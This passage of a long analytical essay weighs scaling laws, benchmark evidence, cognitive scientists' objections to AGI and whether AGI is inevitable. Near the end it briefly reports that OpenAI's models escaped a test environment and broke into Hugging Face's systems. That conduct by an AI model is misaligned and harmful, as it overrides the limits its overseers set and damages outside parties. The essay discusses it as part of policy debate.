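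The original group also gave far too narrow a range for the exponent that describes how model size should grow with computation. They put it between 0.454 and 0.455, but Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirms that the range should have been more than forty times as wide, but still finds that model size and data should grow together.

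The coefficients also depend on the text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits the same formula to several collections of text and gets values of E from 1.37 to 2.40. A scaling law describes one family of models on one kind of text, and it may not hold outside the range of the experiments.

### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

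Richard Sutton, who helped develop reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that for 70 years AI researchers had kept trying to build in their own ideas about how people think. This helped at first, he wrote, but general methods that could use more computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually worked better. In chess, for example, massive search outperformed programs that imitated human understanding, and IBM's Deep Blue used it to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

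If Sutton is right, AI engineers have little to learn from cognitive science, and the success of scaling did not come from understanding the mind. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere, for instance into designing convolutional networks. Even Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge that its programmers added with grandmasters' help. Sutton's lesson also does not show that scaling will lead to AGI, because a method can outperform all its rivals and still fall short of human abilities.

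Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, made the stronger claim in 2020, after OpenAI's GPT-3 had picked up new tasks from a few examples in its input. According to his scaling hypothesis, once engineers have a network design that works on many kinds of data, they only need to make the network bigger and train it on more data. Sophisticated abilities will then appear, he argues, because they are the easiest way for the network to reduce its error. Unlike Sutton, Branwen supports his claim with neuroscience, citing the uniformity of the cortex and Herculano-Houzel's work on primate brains. The neuroscience is the weaker half of his case, given that pilot whales have more cortical neurons than people do.

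The stronger half of the argument from scaling is that predicting text well takes much more than grammar, as Agüera y Arcas also argues. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a calculation, and that a model gives the right token a probability of 90% if it can do the calculation and 1% if it can't. The average loss of the two models would differ by ln(90)/1,000, or about 0.0045. An improvement too small to see on most charts could therefore reflect an important new ability. For the same reason, researchers can't tell from the loss which ability a model has gained.

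### From lower error to better performance

To argue from scaling laws to AGI, one has to assume that lower prediction error leads to better performance on tasks, that success on tasks shows general ability, and that the trend will continue.

Chinchilla is good evidence that models with lower error do better on tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6%, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later. But Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Hoffmann and colleagues also had only these two models to compare at that scale.

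Task performance can also jump while the loss falls smoothly. In 2022 Jason Wei and his colleagues listed dozens of "emergent" abilities, which larger models had and smaller ones lacked. If abilities appear without warning, a scaling law can't predict them. Rylan Schaeffer and his colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric, which can make steady improvement look sudden. For example, if a test counts a five-digit answer as correct only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3% (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). At 80% accuracy per digit it will score 33%, and at 95% it will score 77%.

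This makes emergence less mysterious but doesn't remove the problem, because anyone who needs a sum done needs all five digits to be right. Forecasters can sometimes overcome it. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on some programming problems from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computation, though it said that other abilities remained hard to predict. Lower loss tends to bring better performance, but we can't work out from a scaling law what loss a model needs to run a laboratory, or whether any loss would be low enough.

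### From tests to general ability

The main reason to think that the tests reflect something general is that scores improved across many subjects. Chinchilla outscored Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, and models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. But a model's training data may have included the test questions. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that such leakage might have inflated Chinchilla's results in some comparisons, because it was trained on four times as much text as Gopher.

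Contamination has since made some important tests unreliable. SWE-Bench Verified asks models to fix real faults in open-source software, so the faults and their fixes are public. Web Directions' *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* summarises a discussion in which two OpenAI staff explained why the company was abandoning the benchmark. Some of the benchmark's checks accepted only one way of writing the solution, and the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the model guessing at details it could not have worked out from the task.

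FrontierMath is harder to contaminate, because Epoch AI commissioned new problems from mathematicians and kept most of them private. When Epoch AI released the test in November 2024, the leading models solved under 2% of the problems. Astra's 98% is on a harder set that Epoch AI added later. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to many of the problems and solutions, although Epoch AI held some back. Outsiders therefore have some reason to be suspicious of a record score from OpenAI.

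Models could not have memorised solutions to problems that were still open. AI systems have now solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that others have independently verified that proof. Between these two results, OpenAI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

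These results show that AI can do original mathematics of the highest standard, but they don't show that it is general, because abilities that occur together in people may not do so in a machine.

### From past growth to future growth

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR gives models software and research tasks and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports a time horizon of under 4 minutes for the first GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

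The time horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on which period is used. Starting from 320 minutes, the time horizon would reach about 19 hours after a year at the slowest of these rates and more than 90 hours at the fastest.

The horizons are imprecise. The range for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time moved by less than 10%. METR may also have had better people attempt the harder tasks, which would distort the trend too.

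A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive, but not the recent part, because the latest models kept up the pace on longer tasks, where difficulty rises faster with length.

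The scaling trend could still run into limits, such as the supply of text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public internet holds about 300 trillion tokens of usable human text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens and about 22,500 times as much computation as Chinchilla. The corrected formula predicts that this model would have a loss of 1.84, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla and a floor of 1.82. This extrapolates far beyond the experiments, but it suggests that models will have little prediction error left to remove by the time the text runs out.

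Electricity is a more distant limit. If each of Astra's 100,000 chips drew a kilowatt, the training run needed 100 megawatts. At fourfold growth a year, developers would reach a run a hundred times as big in a little over three years. With the same chips, it would need 10 gigawatts, roughly as much as Belgium uses. In under seven years they would reach a run ten thousand times as big, which would need more than a quarter of the world's electricity. More efficient chips would delay these limits, but growth at the present rate cannot last for decades.

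Progress might continue without such growth if AI speeds up the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main conclusion is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the acceleration. This is important evidence against an approaching plateau. But outsiders can't check it properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

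### What now counts as extending current AI

In 2020 "scaling" meant a bigger network, more text and more computation. Ilya Sutskever, one of the people most responsible for that approach, told Reuters in November 2024 that its gains had levelled off. Most of what developers have added since then falls under four headings:

- **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** A model writes out many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely.
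- **Longer thinking time.** The finished model writes thousands of words of private reasoning before it answers, or makes many attempts and picks one.
- **Tools.** The model can search the web, or write a program and run it.
- **Teams of agents.** An agent is a model that works through a task step by step using tools. One copy can divide up a job, and others can do the parts and check one another's work.

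Extra attempts are very valuable when a program can check the results. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. A proof-checking program can pick out a successful proof of a theorem, but no program can identify the best of 50 proposed research topics.

These additions make the scaling claim more plausible, because developers no longer rely on a single method that might stop producing gains. They also make it harder to refute. Branwen's hypothesis would have been wrong if much bigger networks had stopped improving. But when the gains from text levelled off, developers turned to reinforcement learning, and many people went on calling the result scaling. The claim can't be refuted if any successful new method counts as an extension of the old ones.

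Critics can also redefine what counts as scaling. Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need help from systems that manipulate symbols by rules, and in 2025 he said the models' growing use of computer code vindicated this view. A believer in scaling would call the code a tool. Astra's record supports the broad scaling claim but is little evidence for or against the narrow one of 2020, so it cannot settle their argument.

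The claim is testable only if people say beforehand what would count as confirming it. They could claim, for instance, that transformers will reach AGI with the four additions above and with weights that stay fixed after training. If AGI then required a network that kept changing its weights as it worked, that claim would be false, even if the network's designers had started from a transformer.

### The record to December 2026

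Several sceptical forecasts have failed. In March 2022 Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He was right that scaling laws are only observations that might stop holding, but AI has made more progress since then than in any comparable earlier period. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one that July. A common objection in 2025 was that language models could only recombine what they had read and would never discover anything. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis refutes that, and Williams adds that AI systems found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software this year.

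More cautious doubts also became outdated. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced very large jumps. He had thought that models might reach a time horizon of 8 hours by then, but they had not. Six months later, the best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

The record in ordinary research work is much less even. OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish its own researchers' tasks without human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results:

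| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depends on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These figures are well below what benchmarks would suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared two estimates of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. One was on METR's measure, which he projected from a wider set of benchmarks, and the other came from OpenAI's internal data. For the same models, the benchmark estimate was 33 times as long. His central estimate for OpenAI's real work was about 12 minutes.

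Naam is right that real work is messier than a benchmark, whose designers have to choose tasks that a program can mark. But the 80% threshold exaggerates the gap. In OpenAI's data, success falls only from 46% to 35% when tasks get twice as long. Because success falls so slowly with length, agents drop below 80% on very short tasks, even though they finish about a third of the jobs that would take a person most of a working day. Some of the failures may be on tasks that were unclear or impossible. And the agents' success rate at least doubled in seven months for both task lengths, which does not look like a plateau.

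Judgement is the clearest remaining gap. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's November update to its measurements, includes longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

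OpenAI's description of its research fits this pattern. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. Reinforcement learning may be slow to change this, because it needs a reward, and nobody may know for years whether a research direction was good.

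## Abilities that cognitive scientists said scaling would not produce

Cognitive scientists have argued against the scaling claim more often than for it. Usually they point to something people do easily and predict that bigger neural networks will not learn to do it. Guerzhoy has sorted sceptical arguments about language models, including many of these, into five kinds:

- **Uncomputable.** No computer could do what people do with language, however long it ran. Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem is of this kind.
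- **Intractable.** A computer could do it in principle but would take far too long.
- **Unlearnable.** A fast enough program may exist, but a language model could not learn it from any amount of data that people could really collect.
- **Not representable.** No setting of the network's parameters would produce the ability. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single layer of artificial nerve cells cannot detect when exactly one of two inputs is on.
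- **Category error.** Human language use is not computation at all, so no program can be doing it.

Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of the arguments amount to claims that language models can't learn something, even when they sound stronger. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that human-level AI needs a model of how the world works and that language models lack one. Since a big enough network could represent such a model, Guerzhoy takes LeCun's claim to be that training on text won't produce it. The finding partly reflects how Guerzhoy sorts arguments, because he treats any claim that language models lack some mechanism as a claim about learning unless he has a reason not to.

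One successful training run can refute a claim that a system cannot learn something. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller wrote that GPT-2 could not correctly complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that no system trained only on text could. GPT-3 could do it the same year.

Some of the other predictions also failed because the ability appeared. In other cases, machines got similar results by a method people don't use, or the ability is still weak.

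### Recombining familiar parts

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published the best-known argument that neural networks lack something essential to thought. Anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". With 1,000 names there are nearly a billion sentences of this form, and nobody learns them one at a time. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and explained it by proposing that thoughts are made of symbols, which the mind rearranges by rules that work for any name. Nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees that it will handle the second sentence if it can handle the first.

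Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that networks do not explain why human minds are always systematic (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*). They did not say that networks could never behave systematically, and *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) points out that they set no limits on what a network could implement. A network that merely happened to be systematic would not answer their objection, but it would be enough for AGI.

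For a long time networks did not behave systematically either. In a test called SCAN, a network learns to turn commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. The training examples include "jump" only on its own, but the test uses it in commands such as "jump around right twice". An ordinary transformer got more than 99% of these commands wrong.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, got much better results by giving a network practice at this kind of problem. They gave 25 people 14 examples from an invented language in which "dax" might mean a red circle, "lug" a blue one and "dax fep" three red circles. The participants then had to work out new phrases, such as "lug fep", and gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. The network, which had only 1.4 million parameters and had practised on 100,000 other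 small languages with different rules, scored 82.4%.

It proves little that these two scores are close, because Lake and Baroni had trained the network to make human-like mistakes about as often as people do. But when they took the best network's most probable answers instead of sampling, every answer was correct. A version of the method also cut the error on the "jump" commands to 0.2%, but it still failed on every SCAN command that required a longer series of actions than it had seen in training.

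Goodale and Mascarenhas then tested Lake and Baroni's most rule-abiding network on 100 new phrases from the same invented language, trying every assignment of words to colours. It was always right on 51 of the phrases and always wrong on 25. Every rule in its practice had produced between two and eight circles, and the network could not learn a rule that meant "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new phrases, but it is hard to believe that people who understood "repeat eight times" would fail to understand "repeat nine times".

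These were tiny networks. In 2023, GPT-4 got 58% of Lake and Baroni's task right without special training for it. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) still reports a gap between networks and people, but a smaller one than ever before. It also notes that about two thirds of the sentences GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure that matched no sentence in its training data. Computer code is a stricter test, because one misplaced symbol can ruin a program. When Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, it had to combine symbols correctly in a great many new ways, or the proof checker would have rejected the result. For practical purposes, the ability has appeared, though small changes in wording can still cause a model to make mistakes.

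In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separately varied the amount and the variety of training data for vision networks. They found that variety, rather than amount, helped networks recognise new combinations of familiar features. Suppose a network must recognise ten shapes in ten colours. If it represents each object as a shape part plus a colour part, 19 well-chosen combinations are enough to determine all 100. Training on more combinations pushed the networks towards this kind of representation, but training on more pictures of the same few combinations did not. Bigger collections of text usually contain more variety too, so variety, rather than size alone, may be why scaling helped language models.

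### Knowing what is relevant

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a problem for programs that reason by logic, which they called the frame problem. If a robot moves a cup, the cup's colour and the position of the door stay the same, but the program cannot assume this unless somebody has specified it. Fodor later generalised this into a problem about relevance. News that a bridge is closed affects a person's drive to work, and also her dinner plans if her guest lives across the river. Almost any other belief could matter in the right circumstances. With 300 beliefs there are about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations, so nobody can check them all. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor concluded that the computational psychology of his day could not explain this kind of thinking.

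Guerzhoy classifies this as an argument that human-level language may be intractable. He says "may" because nobody claims that people always solve the frame problem exactly. People often overlook relevant facts, so a machine only has to notice them about as well as people do.

Language models use an operation called attention, which compares each word with each earlier one, instead of searching through combinations of beliefs. A text of 300 words requires about 45,000 comparisons each time the model runs the operation. The model learns in training which words tend to matter to which. This shortcut sometimes fails. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and his colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some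 models subtracted the five small kiwis. Accuracy fell for every model they tested, by up to 65%.

People make similar mistakes. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 young pupils that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of the pupils calculated an age from those numbers.

Models have improved a great deal since 2024. OpenAI estimates that its agents now finish about a third of the research tasks that would take a person most of a working day. To do so, the agents have to pick out the relevant files and results from many irrelevant ones. Machines can therefore do much of what Fodor found mysterious, though probably in a different way from people. They are still weak at the most open-ended version of the problem, which includes deciding which questions are worth asking.

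### Models of the world

In 2017 Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued that people learn quickly because they build models of what causes what, starting from an infant's grasp of objects and other people. They illustrated this with Frostbite, a video game in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. After about 924 hours of practice, DeepMind's game-playing network scored less than a tenth as much as human players who had practiced for two hours. According to a Quanta Magazine interview with Melanie Mitchell, another network of this type had to relearn its game if somebody moved the paddle up by a few pixels.

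LeCun predicted in a 2022 podcast that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because he believed that no text explains this. Within about a year, OpenAI's models could correctly say what happens to the object. LeCun had underestimated how much models can infer about the physical world from text that never states it outright.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a more principled objection. He concluded that systems that learn only from records of what happened cannot reason about interventions. For example, a falling barometer is a sign of rain, but pushing its needle down does not bring rain. If it rains on 70% of days when the needle is low and on 20% of days overall, forcing the needle down leaves the probability at 20%. No one could tell from records of needles and weather alone that the needle is only a sign. But text also includes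 people's explanations of what causes what and reports of their experiments, and most people know about barometers from similar second-hand sources.

AI agents can now also intervene for themselves, for instance by changing a program and rerunning it. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra learned by trial and error more efficiently than the typical person who succeeded at them. This is nearly the reverse of the Frostbite result, although Astra started with a great deal of general knowledge and DeepMind's network started with none.

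Researchers have also looked for world models inside networks. In 2022 Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity with an error of under 2%. When they changed the activity to represent a different position, the network chose moves that were legal in the new position. Networks can also do well without a sound model. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and his colleagues trained a network on New York taxi journeys. It gave nearly perfect directions, but the street map they reconstructed from it included impossible streets. When they closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%.

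So language models do acquire world models, often patchy ones. None of these results tests skill with real objects, which would need a robot.

### Learning from little

By age 13, a child may have heard about 100 million words, while Meta trained its model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). At the same pace, the child would need more than a million years to hear that much.

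Well before there were language models, linguists based arguments on how little language children hear. From the 1960s, Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be, because what they hear is consistent with too many wrong rules. For example, English speakers turn "The man who is tall is happy" into the question "Is the man who is tall happy?" A learner who had heard only simple questions might conclude that the first "is" moves to the front, and say "Is the man who tall is happy?" In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got 30 children aged three to five to ask questions like this. The children made other mistakes, but never that one.

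Large language models have learned excellent grammar without any built-in constraints specific to language. This refutes the view that such constraints are necessary whatever the amount of data, but Chomsky's argument was about the amount a child gets. Researchers started the BabyLM Challenge in 2023 to test that argument. Competitors train models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. The usual test uses pairs of sentences such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and measures how often the model assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. The winner of the second challenge scored about 86%, compared with about 89% for individual people and 50% for guessing. It scored only about 58% on a test of basic knowledge about the world, for which guessing would also get 50%. The amount of language a child gets seems to be enough for a network to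 learn most of the grammar in these tests, but very little about the world.

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, find that models with realistic amounts of data generally remain below the human level on grammar. They also explain why the comparison favours the machines:

- Developers let a model read the same text several times, often ten, so that 100 million words become a billion. A child hears each sentence once.
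- Much of the text is nothing like what a child hears. Speech to children made up only about a tenth of the training data of the second challenge's winner.
- Choosing the better of two sentences is easier than judging one by itself, as people can.

When Aditya Yedetore and his colleagues trained networks only on transcripts of conversations with children, fewer than ten million words, the networks tended to form questions by the wrong rule. Unlike the networks, a child can see what her parents are talking about and ask them questions, and evolution has given her a helpful inductive bias. The experiments can't show which of these advantages matters most.

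A network that learns slowly in training can learn quickly afterwards. Given three examples of a new task, a language model can often complete a fourth with no change to its weights. *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (Irie and Lake, 2024) attributes this ability to practice. Internet text is full of passages whose beginning shows how to continue, so a model that predicts text well has to become good at learning from examples.

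Machines have therefore reached human-level language in a very different way from children, and they still cannot learn as efficiently as a child does. This inefficiency may not matter for AGI where text is plentiful, but it matters more in fields with little data, such as the study of a rare disease.

### Learning after training

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a neural network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2. As it learned the second set of sums, it forgot the first almost completely. People don't forget how to add 1 when they learn to add 2. Researchers call the network's problem catastrophic forgetting.

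A network with two weights can show how this forgetting happens. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and training has set both weights to 1, so that it correctly gives 2 for the inputs 1 and 1. It is then trained on a second task, in which the inputs 1 and 0 should give 0. Only w₁ affects the answer, so training reduces w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1. The network now gets the second task right but gives 1 instead of 2 on the first. Weights of 0 and 2 would have solved both tasks, but training on the second alone could not raise w₂. As Irie and Lake put it, forgetting is entirely compatible with the training objective, which is to do well on the current task.

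In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids forgetting old knowledge as it learns by using two systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them, often during sleep, while the cortex learns slowly from a mixture of old and new. Developers can similarly mix old examples into new training, but this requires keeping the old data, and repeating the process for every user and every day's work would be expensive. Irie and Lake describe another approach, in which a network practises learning one task after another and is rewarded for remembering all of them. They still call continual learning an unsolved challenge.

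Developers mostly avoid it by leaving a model's weights fixed after training and giving it long inputs and files of notes, much as a patient with amnesia might rely on a diary. This works better than one might expect, but skills such as driving are harder to write down than facts. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest how much depends on what a model can carry forward, but those games are short. Someone who has been in a job for a year has learned thousands of small things about it, many of which she could not put into words, and a model with fixed weights has no obvious way to do the same. This objection has probably held up better than any of the other classic ones.

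### Language and thought

There is strong evidence that language and thought are separate in people. Rosemary Varley and her colleagues reported in 2005 on three men with severe brain damage who could no longer tell "The lion hunted the man" from "The man hunted the lion". All three could still tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve arithmetic problems with brackets. In healthy people, Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues have found a network of brain areas that responds strongly to sentences but hardly at all to arithmetic or logic puzzles.

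Kyle Mahowald, Fedorenko and their colleagues applied this distinction to machines in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, which first appeared in 2023. They defined formal competence as knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge and an understanding of other people. They argued that predicting words had given models nearly complete formal competence but uneven functional competence. They expected that closing the gap would require separate modules, which might be built in or emerge from suitable training.

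This was one of the better forecasts. The big improvements in reasoning after 2023 came largely from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and from outside tools, not only from predicting more text. But developers applied this training to the language model itself, without needing a separate reasoning system. The model reasons by writing out words, which people with severe aphasia cannot do.

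Whether language and reasoning are separate inside language models is still unclear. In 2024 Badr AlKhamissi and his colleagues used Fedorenko's method to find the units that respond most to sentences in 18 models. Disabling a small number of these units badly damaged a model's language, while disabling random ones did not. They found specialised units for reasoning in some models but not in others, so the separation of language and reasoning in the human brain is evidently not the only arrangement that can work.

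### What a test score can hide

Mitchell thinks that high scores often give a false idea of what machines can do. In Quanta Magazine she distinguishes performance from competence. A student who has memorised a worked solution performs well on that problem, but fails if the teacher changes it slightly. A student who understands the subject can also perform badly by freezing in the exam. In one of her examples, an AI system was good at answering questions about scientific diagrams, but it could also do this without seeing the diagrams, because the wording of the questions gave away the answers.

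In 2025 Claas Beger, Mitchell and their colleagues asked models to solve coloured-grid puzzles and state the rule they used. When the puzzles were in text form, the best models got about as many right as people did. But the models' rules relied more often than people's on superficial features that happened to fit the examples, which scoring the answers alone would not have shown.

She also warns against treating a job as a list of tasks. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training as radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they could. AI systems have since beaten doctors on benchmarks, yet there is now a shortage of radiologists.

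One could reply that definitions of AGI require only performance. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, count a correct answer regardless of how the machine reached it. Griffiths and colleagues find that neural networks now do about as well as people at combining ideas and producing new ones when both are judged by the same standards, but they also call for tests that would distinguish networks from people more sharply.

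The reply is right about definitions, but Mitchell's distinction is still useful. The student who memorised the solution is a problem only because he will fail the altered question, which is also a failure of performance. A definition that covers the whole range of mental tasks includes the altered questions. Competence therefore matters mainly for prediction. Nobody can test a machine on everything, so buyers and forecasters have to use the tests it has passed to guess how it will do on other tasks. They can guess better if they know how it passed those tests.

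### Doubts about imminent AGI

Some researchers think that missing ideas make AGI unlikely any time soon. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, a group of philosophers and computer scientists that includes Julian Togelius, call the expectation of imminent AGI "baseless". They were answering a paper by Alan Chan and others, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which predicted that AI would fully automate AI research by 2028. They give several reasons:

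- Progress depends on many things, such as network design, hardware, data and training environments, and any of them could become a bottleneck.
- AGI might require discoveries in cognitive science that nobody has made yet.
- Nobody knows how to build AGI, or they would have done it already.
- Writing and debugging code is not enough to show that AI systems could work out how to build it themselves.

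The first two are good reasons for uncertainty. Continual learning, for example, could need an idea that nobody has had. The third is weaker. People can know how to build something years before they have the money or the chips, and developers often train abilities into a network without knowing how the network will produce them. Quanta Magazine reports that a trained model has solved Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, a long-standing question in geometry, although nobody knew how to write a program that could solve it. On the fourth, AI systems now do much more than write code, but they are still weak at choosing research directions.

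Hattiangadi and colleagues also draw too strong a conclusion. If there could be bottlenecks that nobody has thought of, that is a reason to be less confident in forecasts of AGI by 2028. But it does not make the probability tiny, because there might equally be no such bottleneck.

### How good a guide the theories have been

Theories of human cognition have been a good guide to what researchers should test. The critics were mostly right about the networks of their own day, which failed to follow the command "jump twice", forgot sums they had learned and played Frostbite badly. Their descriptions of these failures also helped others fix them. Lake, who had documented several of the failures, later showed how practice could reduce one of them.

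Cognitive scientists' theories have predicted poorly what networks could never learn. Critics often reasoned from how people acquire an ability, or from what they assumed text could teach, and both were unreliable. Mitchell herself says she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could achieve so much.

The predictions that have held up best are about how networks learn. Networks still need far more data than a child does, and they still don't learn continuously from their work as people do. These predictions may have held up because they are based more on direct observation of the training method than on a theory of the mind.

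Critics who said in 2020 that size alone would not be enough have a fair case, because more varied data, practice at learning, rewards for correct reasoning and outside tools all contributed to the improvements. They have a weaker case against the broader claim that further development of these systems would produce the missing abilities, since the additions came within a few years and most of them left the basic network in place. A missing ability is therefore a good reason to doubt that today's systems are AGI, but a much weaker reason to expect that their successors will lack it.

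## What it would take for AGI to be inevitable

Even if developers can give future systems every ability that today's lack, AGI will exist only if somebody decides to build it. People who call AGI "inevitable" could mean any of three things:

- AGI will come whatever anyone does.
- AGI will come if research continues.
- AGI will probably come.

Taken literally, the claim that AGI will come "whatever anyone does" is almost certainly false, because it includes the case in which everybody refuses to build it. Training Astra took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and people would assemble that many only on purpose. The claim that AGI will come if research continues could be true even if a ban were easy. The claim that AGI will probably come also depends on how likely people are to continue the research. If there is a 90% chance that research continues, a 90% chance that it then succeeds, and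 no other way to get AGI, the probability of AGI is 81%.

An event can be nearly certain and still depend on a choice. FIFA will almost certainly hold a World Cup in 2030, but it could cancel the tournament. "Nobody can stop it" can mean that no individual can stop something, or that even everyone acting together can't. When the front rows at a concert stand up, everyone behind them has to stand to see. No single person can get the audience to sit down again, but the audience could do it together.

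Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, no longer claims that AI can't be slowed much, but he still claims that it can't be stopped. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he called stopping AI or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable", and thought its creation was "probably inevitable" from the moment people invented the transistor. By September he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down, after AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, still describes stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable".

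Sam Altman has also said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both executives now treat the speed of AI development as something people can choose, which is hard to reconcile with the view that decisions make no difference. But statements from two executives can't show what people usually mean by "inevitable".

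### The argument from competition

The best argument for inevitability has four premises:

1. AGI is feasible.
2. Many companies and governments want it.
3. None of them can stop the others.
4. Research will not end before one of them succeeds.

If all four premises are true, somebody will build AGI. The sciences of the mind bear only on feasibility, and the other premises are about economics, politics and history. Even if each premise has a 90% probability given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true is only 66%.

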